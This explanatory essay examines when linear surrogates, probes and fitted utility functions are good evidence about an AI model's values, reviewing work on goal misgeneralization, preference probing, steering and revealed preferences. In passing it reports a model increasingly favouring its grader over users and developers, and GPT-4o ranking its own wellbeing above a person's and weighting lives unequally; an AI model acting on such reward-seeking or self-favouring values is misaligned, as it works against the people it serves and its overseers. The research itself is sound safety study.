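# When a linear surrogate of a learned objective is good evidence about what a model values

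## What a linear surrogate is and what it is asked to show

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers choose a score, such as a reward for finishing a task or for giving an answer that people rate highly, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to raise that score. After training, the developers know which score they used, but they have no list of the goals the network pursues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, puts it this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

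A network's *learned objective* is whatever the network promotes through its outputs, which may differ from the reward used to train it. A *linear surrogate* is a weighted sum of features that researchers fit to the network's outputs or internal activations and then use as a summary of that objective. Researchers use the same fit to support quite different claims about what the network values, and how much evidence the fit provides depends on the claim.

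### The reward and the learned objective

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of a learned objective that differs from the reward. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

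"Run right" was a guess at what the agent had learned. An agent heading for a tall, left-facing wall would have behaved the same way, and the evidence favoured "run right" only after further experiments. Performance in training could not distinguish these two goals from each other or from "get the coin", since all three lead to the same moves there. Placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it.

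Language models in everyday use show milder versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures above answers that didn't. The reward applied only when the Nerdy setting was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the setting off. A verbal tic is barely an objective, but the episode shows that behaviour produced by a reward can spread beyond the setting where the reward applied.

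More worryingly, a model might learn to pursue the approval of whatever grades it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, wants the opposite. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. The difference between the copies' outputs shows whether the model favors the grader's preferences or the other authority's. Across saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the model's preference for the grader tended to increase.

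A model that serves its user and a model that serves its grader will write the same code much of the time. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behaviour in training can still lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. There may also be no single answer to what motivates a model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many similar attributions of beliefs may give identical predictions in the situations people care about, with no fact about which one a system really has.

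### Three kinds of surrogate

Suppose a chat model is asked to debug a short program and to write a limerick about cheese, and must choose one to complete. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on two models with downloadable weights, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using a pool of 6,000 tasks that included ordinary requests, mathematics and harmful requests.

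The most direct surrogate is a *utility model*, which gives each task a score, with higher scores for tasks the model picks more often. In its simplest form, it is a weighted sum with one on/off feature per task. It is fitted using only the model's choices.

A *linear probe* looks inside. While a network processes an input it computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and a probe predicts some quantity from them:

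score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations and w holds one weight for each of them. The product w·x multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues took the utility u of each task as the quantity to predict, and fitted the probe by regularised least squares (ridge regression), which means finding the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (uᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

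The sum measures how far the probe's scores are from the utilities. The term with α penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights trained on only 4,000 tasks could otherwise fit chance patterns in the data. Another 1,000 tasks were used to choose α, and a separate 1,000 to test the result.

A surrogate can also be fitted to copy a network's outputs. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) takes a network f and finds the linear function g whose outputs have the smallest average squared difference from those of f. The fit does not use the task's correct answers. Training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, is called *distillation*, and the student need not be linear.

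*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it summarises, on a stated set of inputs. For numerical outputs the usual measure is

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where E is the average over the inputs and Var the variance of the network's output. A perfect match gives 1. A surrogate that does no better than always guessing the network's average output gives 0. Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x·sin(x), which it learned well, and the best linear copy of that network scored about −0.01: a straight line has almost nothing to say about a wave.

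A surrogate's fidelity should be reported together with the set of inputs it was measured on, because it can differ between sets. In Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices, the linear copy had a fidelity of about 0.65 for the middle of the income range, where the network had trained, and 0.29 for the bottom tenth. This is an effect of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs used for fitting and those the fit is later applied to.

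For choices, *pairwise accuracy* is often a more natural measure. It is the share of pairs in which the model picked the option the surrogate scored higher, and random guessing gets 50%. It checks only the order of the scores, so a surrogate can get every pair right and still be badly wrong about how much more the model favours one task than another.

Probes read activations and leave them alone. *Steering* changes them while the network runs, by adding a chosen vector:

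h′ = h + c·w

where h is the original activation vector, w the direction of interest (here the probe's weights) and c the strength of the push, negative to push the other way. If the model's choices follow, something along that direction has an effect on them.

### Why linear

Linear summaries take little compute to fit, anyone can inspect their weights, and the same w that is used to read a quantity can also be used to change it. Their simplicity is also a safeguard. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the target property from unrelated signals, in which case its success is better evidence about the probe than about the network. There is also a good deal of evidence that networks encode many features as directions in activation space. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which in its strong form applies to all features and in its weak form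 only to some.

The strong form is false as a general law. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because it covers only some features and any counterexample can be dismissed as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose that such claims should always name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. They illustrate the need for this with a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify pieces as black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to classify them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces reached 99%. The network had encoded the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not first considered.

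The same difficulty arises when looking for a model's values, where the right terms are less well known. A linear probe can fail even if the network does represent what it favours. A probe that succeeds may also fail to transfer to other settings. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can shift between layers or languages.

### Four claims that a surrogate may support

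People use surrogates to support claims of very different strength. In the two-task case they are as follows.

1. Summary: the scores reproduce the choices the model made in this test.
2. Prediction: the scores also predict its choices elsewhere, for new tasks or in other contexts.
3. Internal variable: the scores correspond to a quantity that the network itself computes and uses when it picks.
4. Motive: that quantity drives the model's conduct across situations, including ones that involve no picking.

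Each can hold while the next fails.

Scores that summarize a model's choices in one context may not predict its choices in another. Language models adopt *personas*, the characters they play in a given context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the helpful Assistant as one such character, which developers refine from the many that a model learns to simulate from its training text. Suppose the scores put debugging above limericks and order nearly all of the Assistant's choices correctly. When Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil character, that persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The Assistant's scores still describe the Assistant's choices fairly well, but using them to predict the evil persona's choices would be slightly worse than guessing.

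A score can predict a model's choices even if the model doesn't represent anything like "this one is better". If the model tends to pick coding tasks, for example, a score that only detects code will predict many new choices. Gilg and colleagues use the term *evaluative representation* for an internal state that encodes how favourable an option is to the model in its context, as opposed to a descriptive property such as the topic. To test how well descriptive information alone predicts choices, they fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a separate program that encodes the text of a task. The probes on the models' own activations did better, and their advantage was larger on topics left out of the fitting.

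The probe predicted utilities better on Qwen, but the causal evidence comes from Gemma, where steering worked. On Qwen, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities of unseen tasks at 0.943, and at 0.872 when the whole topic was new. On Gemma, the correlations were 0.867 and 0.834. Adding the vector to the text of one task and subtracting it from the other moved Gemma's chance of picking the favoured task from about 0.01 to about 0.99 across the range of strengths, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The methods tried on Qwen produced no comparable swing. The correlation of 0.943 is no reason to think that Qwen has a variable with this causal role, though it may still have one, since its architecture may respond differently to a push at a single layer.

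Barez and colleagues point out that a network's activations can hold leftover information that no later step uses, and that a probe will still find it. Steering comes closer to testing whether the model uses the information, though a push may disturb several features at once. Even on Gemma, Gilg and colleagues found several mutually orthogonal probes that all track preferences on the original kind of task, so the vector is not the only candidate. They claim to have found a preference direction, but not that it is the only one.

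Finally, an internal variable need not be a motive. The direction in Gemma strongly influences which task the model picks, but a choice test cannot show whether it also affects how carefully the model then debugs the program. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures choice and effort separately. It uses only the choice from trials with two tasks, and rates effort and performance in other runs where the model does each task separately. There is reason to expect a gap between choice and effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied seven models whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and found that promising a preferred outcome did not improve their work.

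The claims need different kinds of evidence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, representational evidence shows what its activations encode, and mechanistic evidence shows whether the model uses what they encode. Behavioural evidence is enough to support a summary or a prediction. A claim about an internal variable needs mechanistic evidence, which the same paper describes as scarce. A claim about a motive needs both mechanistic evidence and behavioural evidence from many settings.

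Researchers disagree about how far up this list a surrogate must get before it counts as evidence about values. Some define a model's values as the utility function that best fits its choices. Others count only internal representations that change the model's choices when someone changes them. A stricter group requires the surrogate to match the network's own computation, so that corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects. Sceptics think fitted values mostly reflect how researchers put the question, or the role the model was playing, and reveal little about the model itself.

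## The view that a model's values are whatever best fits its choices

Economists routinely infer what people value from their choices. They record what someone buys at different prices, find a utility function that would lead to those purchases, and treat that function as the person's preferences. Some researchers take the same approach to language models. On this view, if one utility function predicts a model's choices across many options, that function is the model's values, regardless of what its activations contain.

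### Why a good fit might be enough

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this approach, called revealed preference, to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 and a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Suppose a shopper buys basket A on Monday, when basket B would have cost no more, then buys B on Tuesday, after prices have changed and A would have been cheaper. Monday's purchase implies that A is at least as good as B, but Tuesday's implies that B is better than A, provided the shopper always prefers to have more. No utility function can produce both purchases. Afriat showed that if a set of purchases contains no such contradiction, even through a longer chain of baskets, some utility function fits all of them.

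Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models this way. A researcher can generate thousands of artificial shopping problems and check the model's answers for contradictions without first deciding what the model should prefer. The theorem works in both directions, so if the answers pass, some utility function fits them. In 2023 work that Andrews reviews, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on such tests, where 1 is perfect consistency, though each problem involved only two goods.

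A model's preferences over a finite list of options are *complete* if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold, there is a utility function U with U(x) > U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y. A model that prefers debugging to limericks, limericks to translation, and translation to debugging has no such function, because debugging would need a higher score than itself. The claim that a model has a utility function can therefore be false, which is partly why it is worth testing.

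A good fit also compresses the data considerably. Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs, but a utility model that gives each option a score and a noise level uses only 1,000 numbers. If those numbers predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting, the choices have a structure that unrelated opinions would lack. The method also needs no access to activations, so it works on commercial models with private weights.

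Applying the method to language models raises two difficulties. First, economic theory assumes a single agent, but a language model can play many characters. Andrews suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions and expecting consistency only within it, which amounts to fitting one utility function per role. Second, many utility functions can fit the same choices. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three tasks give the same ranking as scores of 100, 2 and 1, so we cannot tell from a ranking alone how much more a model values one option than another.

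Andrews also warns that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible aims. The view is compatible with this warning because it is about what a model values, not whether those values are good.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the best-known application of this view to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". For each question, they showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders because some models favour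 one letter whatever it stands for.

Asking about every pair would have been expensive, so the researchers used the early answers to choose which questions to ask next. They started with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appeared equally often and fitted a first set of utilities. They then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and few comparisons so far, refitting the utilities each time. Asking a model to choose between outcomes with very different utilities adds little information. For the same number of questions, this method gave a more accurate utility model than picking pairs at random.

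Real answers vary from one run to the next, so the utility model has to allow for noise. Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

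P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5. The square root is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If the means differed by 2, it should pick x about 98% of the time. Fitting the model means finding values of μ and σ that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the observed frequencies.

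The noise makes the distances between scores meaningful. At the same noise level, an option that wins 98% of the time must be further ahead than one that wins 84% of the time. The scale is still arbitrary, because the probabilities don't change if you add a constant to every μ or multiply every μ and σ by the same positive number.

### How coherent the choices were

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random within each pair. This is a strong result, although many of the comparisons were easy because the outcomes ranged from kayaks to asteroid strikes.

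The evidence on completeness is weaker. The researchers found that larger models chose more decisively and answered variations of the same question more consistently. But an indifferent model can have complete preferences too, and a question that allows only "A" or "B" gives a model little opportunity to show that it has no view.

They then tested whether the utilities behaved as decision theory says they should when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

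U(L) = Σᵢ pᵢ U(oᵢ)

A 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing should therefore have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The researchers fitted utilities to lotteries from the models' choices and compared them with the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The gap was smaller in larger models. The same was true of lotteries with unstated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, where the model had to estimate how likely each candidate was.

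A related test used 20 small scenarios in which one situation made a good or bad ending more likely, as working hard makes a promotion more likely. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave a starting situation matched the value it gave the likely endings. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, so that hard work made promotion less likely. The models' utilities were evidently tied to ordinary expectations about cause and effect.

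All of these tests use the same kind of forced choice, but Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60% of cases. That is far better than chance with so many paintings to choose from, and it is the study's best evidence that the scores predict anything beyond A-or-B answers. However, these questions still test what a model says it would do, and in Zhou and Ackerman's incentive experiments, wider utility gaps did not produce better work.

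The comparison with economics is looser here than it appears, because a shopper pays for the basket and takes it home, while a model's answer about an asteroid has no consequences. Economists call such answers *stated preferences*, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly collected these.

Later tests have been less favourable. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of choices between moral principles, varying the severity of the situations and the order of presentation. No model was consistent across all 12 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 sets that each fitted a single ranking. Across the five models, 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set fitted a single ranking. The model applied its ranking decisively, choosing the higher principle at least nine times in ten, in only 8 of those 36. This test is stricter than counting cycles in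 random triples, because a whole set has to fit and the options are more similar.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests completeness, transitivity and two conditions on lotteries. According to Andrews, violations were widespread but fell substantially when models reasoned more before answering. For the lottery conditions, though, the researchers told the models to act as money-maximisers, so those scores measure how well a model can follow an assigned goal and are little evidence of what it prefers without one. Andrews considers the strength of the original finding about larger models contested.

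### Reading utilities from inside the model

With an open-weight model, researchers can observe more than its answers. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts these into probabilities. For two options with scores u_A and u_B, at the standard setting, the relative odds are

P(A) / P(B) = exp(u_A − u_B)

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use this same formula for a chooser with noisy utilities, whose noise distribution differs slightly from Thurstone's. An economist has to infer a human subject's utilities but can read an open-weight model's directly.

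The equivalence proves less than it might seem to, because it holds for every word a language model produces, including the next word of a soup recipe. Whether the scores express a preference depends on how they behave when the options change. Buchanan and Foster tested this with investment portfolios, each described by an expected return m and a standard deviation s. They fitted a quadratic utility function:

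V = m − β(s² + m²)

All twelve models in the study had a positive β, which means that they gave up some return to avoid risk. For the seven open-weight models, the formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the score gaps between portfolios, after correcting for the position of the options.

The rankings were very consistent, with eleven of the twelve models scoring above 0.95 for transitivity, where 1 is perfect. The strength of the preferences was much less consistent. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two shifted the odds between those two. On a scale where 1 means no shift, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. A surrogate can therefore get the order of a model's preferences right while its estimate of their strength depends on which other options are available.

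Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on their models' activations to predict the fitted utilities. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the utility model itself. They took this as evidence of "emergent internal representations", a stronger claim than the revealed-preference view needs. They did not steer along the probe directions or otherwise intervene on the activations, so whether the models used this information remains open.

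They did change one model's preferences by further training. They had another model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the assembly's choices. Agreement with the assembly's majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The experiment shows that training the model directly on answers to preference questions changed its choices, and that the change carried over to new pairs. It does not test whether the quantity their probes had found caused those choices.

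### Exchange rates

The most widely noticed results in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates between lives. By the researchers' estimate, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get such figures, they asked about different quantities of each good, fitted utilities as before, and then drew a curve through the utilities for each good X:

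U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of units, a_X sets how quickly utility rises with quantity, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. The exchange rate comes from finding quantities of two goods with equal utility. If both goods have the same a, the result is

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

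The exponential makes this rate sensitive to errors in the b values. With a = 0.5, an error of 0.5 in one b value changes the rate by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so a true rate of 4 to 1 could come out as 11 to 1 or 1.5 to 1. In the earlier Thurstonian example, where each variance was 0.5, a utility gap of 0.5 raises the chance of choosing an option from 50% to 69%. The effect is larger when the curve is flatter. With a = 0.25, the same error changes the rate by a factor of 7.4.

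The calculation can also make a moderate preference look extreme. With a = 0.5, a rate of ten to one requires b values that differ by only 1.15. At the same noise level as before, a model with that gap would pick the favoured life in a one-for-one choice about seven times out of eight. That is a clear and worrying bias, but a less drastic one than "ten lives for one" suggests.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the curves often fitted very closely, and they dropped any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. At that limit, a typical error is about 0.22 units of utility, which is still a factor of about 1.6 in quantity when a is 0.5.

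In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured how much exchange rates vary in practice. They repeated the Thurstonian fit on five models with 50 outcomes, placing the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, though it was less stable among outcomes about human lives, where the average was 0.88. They calculated exchange rates more simply, by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89.

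Any exchange rate that divides one fitted number by another becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), which studies how people and models divide tasks between human workers and AI, deals with this by comparing the inverse of each rate. A published exchange rate should at least come with its margin of error and the wording of the question that produced it.

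### Prices, costs and beliefs

Other researchers fit utilities to a narrower kind of decision, where the trade-off has a natural unit. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models book hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 questions offered two rooms that differed in price and six other features. The researchers fitted a utility that is a weighted sum of the features:

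U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₆x₆ − β_price × price

The model's *willingness to pay* for a feature is its weight divided by the weight on price, β_k / β_price. This is the extra cost that would cancel out the feature's appeal. The table shows some results in Hong Kong dollars per night, next to estimates from an earlier study of human guests.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
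|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Hotel club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Prices make a model's trade-offs easy to compare with a person's, and they also make some failures obvious. For several smaller models, the fitted weights implied a preference for higher prices, and those models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered. Reusens and colleagues left them out of the main results. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's implied willingness to pay for club access rose to over HK$92,000, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The likely reason is that price had almost stopped affecting its choices, so the weight for club access was divided by a price weight close to zero.

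The weighted sum fitted the three larger models fairly well, with scores of 0.63, 0.80 and 0.92 on a measure where 0 is no better than ignoring the features. But the researchers fitted it to all 240 choices, so the scores measure how well it summarises those bookings, not how well it would predict new ones.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied a different kind of trade-off, in polite speech. They gave models situations in which a speaker has to comment on, say, a friend's bad cake. The model chose from four descriptions and their negations. The researchers explained its choices with a weighted sum of three utilities: how informative the phrase is about the speaker's real opinion, how good it makes the friend feel, and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to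 project. The weights moved in the expected direction when the researchers prompted for informative or for kind answers. On held-out data, the fitted weights had half the error of randomly chosen weights, a fairly weak baseline.

A surrogate like this is more informative than a single score per option because each weight has a meaning, but the researchers have to choose the features in advance. If a model's choices also depended on something else, such as how quickly the conversation would end, that factor would have no weight of its own and might distort the other three.

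All of these methods face a further problem when the results of a choice are uncertain, because a decision then depends on what the model believes as well as on what it wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address this by eliciting the two separately. They gave four model configurations descriptions of patients and asked for one of three decisions: the patient has the condition, the patient does not, or defer. In a separate prompt, they asked how likely the condition was. If that probability is p, the expected costs of the three decisions are

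- diagnose the condition: (1 − p) × c_FP
- rule it out: p × c_FN
- defer: c_defer

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed case. The researchers then found the relative costs that best explained the decisions.

Inferring a model's values from its choices requires knowing its beliefs. Suppose a model diagnoses diabetes instead of ruling it out. If it assigns diabetes a 30% probability, the decision makes sense only if a missed case is at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigns a 70% probability, the same decision makes sense even if a missed case is less than half as bad. An observer who doesn't know the probability could mistake a model that considers diabetes likely for one that puts more weight on avoiding missed cases.

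The results give some support to judging models by their choices rather than by their descriptions of themselves. The fitted costs reproduced between 61% and 82% of the models' decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models stated when Yamin and colleagues asked them directly reproduced only 24% to 58%. However, some of the better fit was easy to achieve, because in several settings the models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring is enough to explain that.

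A harder test is whether the fitted costs stay the same when something else changes. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted the improvement by simulating a decision-maker with the same beliefs and the new costs. The predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. Refitting the costs after the instruction raised the correlation to 0.91, but that calculation uses the same decisions it is meant to explain.

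The researchers then left the costs unchanged and gave the models the correct probability for each patient. If the fitted costs were stable values, better information should have changed the decisions in a predictable way, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. Merely seeing a probability in the prompt made the models defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Costs that change when a model receives better information describe how it decided under one prompt but poorly predict what it will do under another.

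## The view that values are internal representations that move choices

Utilities and costs fitted to a model's choices don't identify what inside the network produces those choices, and some researchers think that is where to look for the model's values. On their view, a surrogate is evidence about those values when it locates an evaluative representation that the model uses to choose.

Suppose a model always picks debugging over limericks. An internal state that means "this is code" would predict those choices as accurately as one that means "this is the better option". We can tell these states apart by turning the model against programming, for example by instructing it to play a character who hates it. This should lower the "better" state for the debugging task but leave the "code" state unchanged, because the task still involves code.

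Gilg and colleagues build three tests on this idea. An evaluative representation should

1. predict the model's preferences in many contexts, including among things that have little else in common,
2. change when the model's preference changes, even if the option stays the same, and
3. alter the model's choice when a researcher alters it.

### What makes a state evaluative

Philosophers disagree about whether a desire requires any particular internal structure. Robert Stalnaker (1984) held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this account, someone who goes to the kitchen whenever she believes there is cake there wants cake, whatever is going on in her head. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who ask in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) whether AI agents have beliefs and desires, place this account among the theories that require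 the least internal structure. Representationalism requires the most, since the agent must have an inner state that stands for the thing desired.

Stalnaker's account is similar to the revealed-preference view but stricter. It requires the dispositions to hold across many actual and possible circumstances, so answers to one kind of forced choice would not be enough.

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI Research who supervised the study by Gilg and colleagues, has written a chapter called *Desire in AI*. Its abstract on PhilPeople gives two reasons to take seriously the question of whether AI systems can have desires. Many AI systems arguably pursue goals, such as winning games or helping users, and many learn by reinforcement, while researchers connect similar forms of learning with desire in humans and animals. Butlin considers arguments on both sides and uses AI systems to test proposed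 definitions of desire.

Two of Butlin's earlier papers suggest that a state can drive behaviour without being a desire or an evaluation. *Why Hunger Is Not a Desire* (2017) sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food. *Directive Content* (2020) is about the difference between a representation that describes an action as having a certain value and one that instructs the system to perform it. In the debugging case, this is the difference between "this task is worth doing" and "do this task". Steering would change the choice either way, so it cannot show which kind of representation the model has.

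Butlin's 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* describes the role of an evaluative state in more detail. Experiences that feel good or bad, the talk's subject, require consciousness, but the other conditions concern only what a state does. It must pick out something, such as an action, a situation or an object, and motivate a response that amounts to a verdict on it. Repeating an action is a verdict in its favour, and backing away from a snake is a verdict against the snake. Butlin contrasts this with a conditioned habit of turning left at a junction, where reaching the junction causes the turn but the turn is not a verdict on the junction.

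Butlin adds, more tentatively, that such states feed into further processing and do not cause actions directly. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fits this description because it has a network that scores possible future positions, and those scores make some moves more likely than others. A deep Q-network, which puts a value on each available action, fits less well because its values are the end product of the evaluation.

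### Predicting preferences from a single task

Gilg and colleagues drew their 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real conversations with ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that bring values into conflict.

The utilities came from choices between pairs of tasks, but the probe was trained on activations recorded at the end of prompts that each contained only one task. The probe therefore cannot be detecting a decision the model has already made between two options. It has to use something in the model's activations for one task to predict how that task fares against others.

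The probe accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in Gemma's utilities and almost nine-tenths in Qwen's when tested on unseen tasks, with utilities from a separate run of choices. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other 13. It still accounted for about 70% of the variation for Gemma and 76% for Qwen.

The direction the probe finds depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. The researchers repeated the fit on Gemma, leaving out one collection of tasks at a time. The utilities of the remaining tasks barely changed, correlating at 0.931 or higher with the original ones. The probe's direction changed more, turning by about 45 degrees when they left out the short instructions. The old and new directions were still much closer than chance, since two random directions in 5,376 dimensions are almost always close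 to 90 degrees apart.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the separate text encoder that predicted utilities less well than the models' own activations, is an imperfect baseline because, as the researchers acknowledge, a probe fitted to utilities may bring out whatever evaluative information the encoder itself contains.

Decoding can prove little on its own. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B play a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. Some prompts said that picking 3 would also bring a moment of pain, and others said that picking 2 would bring pleasure. When 3 came with pain, the model almost never picked it. A linear classifier could tell the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, using activations from the first two layers. But the prompts contain the word "pain" or "pleasure", and a classifier that only counted words and word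 pairs recovered much of the same signal. Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored the classifiers on the same prompts.

Their steering result is stronger evidence. They subtracted the average activations on pain prompts from those on pleasure prompts, and added multiples of the difference to the model's activations while it ran. This changed how much the model favored 2 over 3, with the largest effect at layer 14 of the 16 they studied.

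### Changing the preference but not the task

Gilg and colleagues first used instructions such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese" to change the models' preferences. For each task, they compared the change in the probe's score with the change in how often the model chose that task. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

A detector that only matched "adore" and "cheese" to a cheese task might do as well, so the researchers made the test harder. In one version, the instruction tells the model that it loves maths and finds cheese tedious, and the task is a maths problem about cheese. The instruction doesn't specify which preference matters more, but the score still followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

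In the subtlest version, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example from being fascinated by TED talks on AI to finding them dull. Both versions mention the subject, so a probe that only measured the overlap between biography and task would give the task the same score under both. The relevant task's score changed the most out of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. This is probably the best evidence that the probe tracks preferences and not just topics, because the rest of the biography stays the same.

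The evil persona is a more drastic change. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. They then inserted a response that fulfilled the request, as if the model had written it, and read the probe's score at the end of that response. The result is a gap:

Δ = average of (score for harmful request − score for harmless request)

For Gemma's default Assistant, Δ was −4.52. When the prompt told the model to play a character who delights in cruelty, Δ rose to +1.15. With a text encoder's representations of the same conversations, Δ rose from −3.23 to −1.01. The wording of the conversation therefore accounts for part of the shift, but the change of sign appeared only in Gemma's activations. Another character, Aura, who believes it has inner experience, brought Δ closer to zero but left it negative, so an unusual persona is not enough to change the sign.

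The reversal is less general than these figures suggest. It was clear only on Gemma at the end of the model's response. At the end of the user's request on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but did not cross it. The encoder is also less purely descriptive than the comparison requires. When an instruction told the model always to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements swapped places, just as the scores from Gemma's activations did. The swap in Gemma's scores under that instruction is therefore little evidence of anything specific to the model's own valuations.

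### Pushing on the direction

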